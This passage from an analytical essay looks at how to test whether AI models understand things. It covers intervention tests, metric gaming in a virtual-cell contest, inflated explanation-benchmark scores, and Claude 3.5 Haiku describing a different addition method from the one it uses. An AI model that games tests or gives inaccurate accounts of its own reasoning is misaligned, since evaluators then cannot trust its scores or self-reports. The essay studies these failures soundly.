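where the second number is for a needle that someone has forced down. Passive records alone reveal only the first number, so a model that relies on correlation will usually fail this test. It may still pass other interventions, as the false model of college applicants did when a coach improved everyone's sporting ability.

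Distribution shift can also expose shortcuts that held-out data from the same source would miss. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. People would also find the likely sentences easier, but someone who had grasped the rule would hardly do four times worse on the others. (GPT-4 is now an old model.)

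Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, say that we can think of the answer to a what-would-happen-if question as a prediction that involves an intervention. People who hold that predicting well amounts to understanding can therefore count tests built on such questions as tests of prediction. But they then have to stop inferring understanding from accuracy on passively collected data, which many well-known scores measure.

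Biologists have tried intervention tests on a large scale. A "virtual cell" is a model that predicts how a cell will change when someone alters it, for example by silencing a gene. More than 1,200 teams submitted results to a 2025 contest for such models, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) notes that simple baselines often match the elaborate models, and that a model can raise its score on common metrics by predicting the reaction that all interventions share. If a general stress reaction makes up 80% of the average squared change in a cell, a model can remove 80% of the squared error by predicting that reaction every time, with no information about what any particular gene does.

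The contest also used a score meant to check whether models could distinguish between interventions. A model scores well if its predicted change for each intervention is closer to the true change for that intervention than to the true changes for others. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all measured genes. Suppose that silencing gene A raises one gene's activity by 10 units, and silencing gene B raises another's by 1. A model predicts that silencing A will raise the first gene's activity by 2. This prediction is 8 units from the true change for A but only 3 from the true change for B, so the model fails. If we multiply the prediction by 1,000, it is 1,990 units from the true change for A and 2,001 from the true change for B, so the model passes even though its prediction is now 200 times too large.

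Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, found the same effect in real data, where multiplying every prediction by a constant raised the score sharply until it levelled off. They consider this an inherent property of such distances, not the result of "hacking". Contestants still exploited scoring flaws, and the newsletter *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (2025) reports that some multiplied their scores just by transforming their data, for example by increasing its variance. It also reports that transformed random data sometimes beat the top models.

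Goodhart's law therefore applied to an intervention test within a single contest, although the problem was the grading rather than the interventions. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) lists metric design among the things the field still needs to improve. The new task uses cell types for which the models have no intervention data.

A system could still pass a well-graded test by storing the results of past experiments. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a table of the effects of silencing each one is feasible. But those genes form about 200 million pairs, so a system that correctly predicted the effects of silencing any pair would almost certainly need something more compact than a table.

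### Explaining an answer

Researchers often ask a model to highlight the words that led to its answer. One way to score the highlights is to delete them and see how far the model's confidence falls:

score = confidence on the whole text − confidence without the highlighted words

One test of an explanation removes the words it highlights and measures how far the model's confidence falls. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, the explanation scores 0.3. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a program that detects when words are missing and then sets the confidence to zero. On film reviews, this raised one method's score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing its predictions or highlights on ordinary reviews. With the same program, randomly chosen highlights scored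 0.65, while the best method without it scored 0.38.

That experiment shows only that developers could inflate the score. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tested whether the main score on a real leaderboard had become less closely related to human ratings over time. Systems on this leaderboard answer questions and pick out the sentences that support their answers. The researchers asked 75 people to rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. For the submitted systems, the correlation between the score and the human ratings fell over time from moderately positive to weak, and for some ratings below zero.

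This fits Goodhart's law, but the evidence covers only ten systems, each rated by only five people. The correlation might also have fallen because later systems had more similar scores, as happens when selection leaves only the top of a range. Human ratings are a proxy too. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred one decision aid but made better decisions with another.

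A system can also explain a subject correctly while misdescribing how it reached its own answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network approximates the sum while another works out its last digit. If the approximate range is 88 to 97, for instance, the only number in it that ends in 5 is 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

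A teacher would give that explanation full marks. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do them by itself. The explanation is therefore poor evidence of how the model adds. The model may still understand addition, since its own method works and it can describe another. People who add quickly in their heads may also describe the method they learned at school. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what they show may be artefacts.

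More capable models may not have better self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. Frontier models' predictions were not detectably more accurate than small models', and they matched the small models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own. The frontier models seem to have learned how AI assistants behave in general.

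Rewarding correct answers alone can make explanations worse. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), this kind of training improved a medical model's correctness by 0.60 points but lowered the factual support for its answers by 0.43. Adding a reward for relying on retrieved evidence improved both. When that evidence was replaced with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 17 points in the model with the extra reward, but by only 5 in the model trained on answers alone, which had mostly been answering from memory.

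Optimising an explanation score does not always make it a worse measure. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to raise scores for how faithfully their written reasoning reflects what they do. Some scores depend on changing the text, for example by inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. Training on one of these raised each of the others in two-thirds of cases. Another type of score depends on removing the knowledge behind a step from the network's weights. Training on that type raised the text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases. It may be harder to raise a score of this type by changing only the wording.

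### Applying a concept one can define

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

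They define an interpretation f as a rule that labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and call the correct one f*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if a person's f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*

A language model might misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, so it could answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong f. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages of painted fronts that Potemkin supposedly built.

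Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. The researchers doubled the failure rate for classification so that guessing would score 1.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
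|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers also asked each model to judge examples it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which suggests that it had no stable interpretation, right or wrong.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the study has no human comparison group. These are good objections, because without a human failure rate we cannot tell how unusual the models' rate is. The post also criticises the doubling, but it wrongly halves all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

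The definition of potemkin understanding is also strict, since it requires f to match f* on every example. A poet who once miscounted a syllable would not count as understanding haiku. A failure rate of forty per cent is too high to dismiss as occasional slips, but a low rate would not show that a model lacks a concept.

It is less clear whether newer models still fail, because the study's results are mixed. The reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself on only about 1.5% of its examples. But when models wrote, answered and graded new questions on a topic, o3-mini disagreed with the expected grade about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

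Later studies of other models have found gaps that vary widely. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised what characters in stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but applied this knowledge correctly in only 27.5% of further questions. On another test the gaps were under 9 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognising. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports that, in a game where firms choose locations, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried one out in 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini carried one out in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the instructions.

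These are mostly small or older models. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem must have applied many definitions correctly, because a proof checker would have rejected any mistake. The strongest models can therefore use difficult concepts, at least in mathematics, but that does not show how often they misapply ordinary ones.

Developers could train a model on the published questions until it passed, so a fair repeat of the test would need new concepts. Inventing definitions is an easy way to get them. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tests models including GPT-6 Astra, uses 1,244 questions that give a familiar word a new meaning. It also describes a contract question that a model answers incorrectly without the contract's definition of a term and correctly with it. A wrong answer can therefore come from missing information rather than an inability to apply a concept.

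### Asking why and what if

Barman and colleagues propose a benchmark for scientific understanding based on abilities. It would have three levels of question:

- What is the charge of the electron?
- Why is charge conserved?
- What would happen to a weight bouncing on a spring if we changed the spring's stiffness?

Someone could answer the question about the electron by looking up a number. The question about the spring requires using an explanation. The time for one bounce is

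T = 2π√(m/k)

where m is the mass of the weight and k is the stiffness of the spring, so making the spring four times as stiff halves the time. Barman and colleagues would also ask what happens if the spring breaks. Someone who can only put numbers into the formula has no value of k to use, while someone who knows why the weight bounces can see that it will fall.

The benchmark is also meant to test people, including people who use a model. An examiner would have to take the model away to find out what those users understand themselves.

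Teaching could provide another test. Krenn and colleagues suggest that a machine has scientific understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert, and that a referee could compare the teacher's and student's explanations. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher may have a bad student, and that the two may give equally wrong explanations. They would instead test the teacher separately and test the student before and after the lessons with different questions.

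Even a test of how well a model teaches can measure something other than understanding. In a case from *SLATE* (2026), GPT-5.4 made slides on Dutch spelling for another model to study. The student's score fell from 70% to 40%, although the student applied the rules perfectly to similar new problems. *SLATE* suggests that the slides had split words into stems and endings, and that the student copied this format when the test required ordinary spelling.

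Barman and colleagues have published only a proposal. *Large Physics Models* (2025) still found no benchmark that specifically targeted scientific understanding. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) has since introduced 220 open what-if questions about science, technology, history and society. Nobody can rerun history to check an answer, so a grader has to judge whether it is plausible. A model could do well on such questions by learning what graders find plausible. On standard physics questions, it could also repeat textbook answers, so Barman and colleagues want examiners to vary the questions and keep the answers off the internet.

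### Whether every test is only another proxy

If each of these tests can fail, a critic may conclude that the search for a better one will never end. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) describes how researchers used chess as a stand-in for machine understanding for nearly 50 years, then abandoned it for other tests, which they also replaced as machines passed them. The paper also discusses whether a hypothetical chatbot that passes every possible test would understand or only behave as if it did.

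Barman and colleagues view understanding as the ability to do the things a better test would measure, so they would say that a system with that ability understands. On their view, part of the problem goes away, because the test samples the goal itself instead of a proxy for something hidden. But any real test contains only a few of the questions that someone who understands could answer, and a system can prepare for those few. For people who think understanding requires something more than behaviour, such as consciousness, no test of behaviour can settle the matter.

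The same doubt applies to human exams, since examiners also have to infer understanding from answers. A student can pass by memorising past papers, and schools that depend on exam results have a reason to encourage this.

The doubt is weaker for people because we know much more about how they go wrong. Few students can memorise enough to pass a varied exam in a subject they don't understand. A model may have been trained on millions of documents, and it can use patterns that no examiner has noticed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how the language model BERT came close to human performance on a test of arguments by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. A test of understanding that works for people may therefore not work for models.

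Examiners can still make such failures less likely. Suppose a system that understands a subject passes a test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 30% of the time. If we think the two equally likely at first, passing five independent tests raises the probability of understanding to 99.6%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a system without understanding has a shortcut that works on all five. The probability falls to 92%, and raising it further would take a different kind of test, on which the shortcut fails, rather than more tests of the same kind.

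A varied test is therefore more useful than a long one. A system that relied on shortcuts to predict interventions, apply newly invented concepts and answer what-if questions would need either a separate shortcut for each task or one that worked for all of them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gives models tasks in an unfamiliar, invented language and takes success as evidence that they work with meaning. Some models showed no discernible ability to follow the rules when the output had to look very different from ordinary text.

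A surprise test helps because developers cannot select models by a score that does not exist yet. Similarly, a student cannot rely on a memorised speech when an oral examiner chooses each question in response to the last answer. But a test can surprise developers only once. Arc Institute has now released the hidden test data from its 2025 contest, which helps researchers but prevents anyone from using the data as a hidden test again.

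A good test should also be much harder to fake than to pass honestly. Predicting the effects of silencing any pair of genes meets this condition better than predicting the effects of silencing any single gene. Still, examiners can test only for differences they have thought of, and developers will eventually learn what kinds of test the examiners favour.

Barman and colleagues suggest asking what-if questions that nobody can answer yet, which are especially hard to prepare for. Scientists could list such questions, record a machine's answers and mark them when the experiments are done. The correct answers could not leak in advance, but the machine might still guess right by luck, and the marking might take years.
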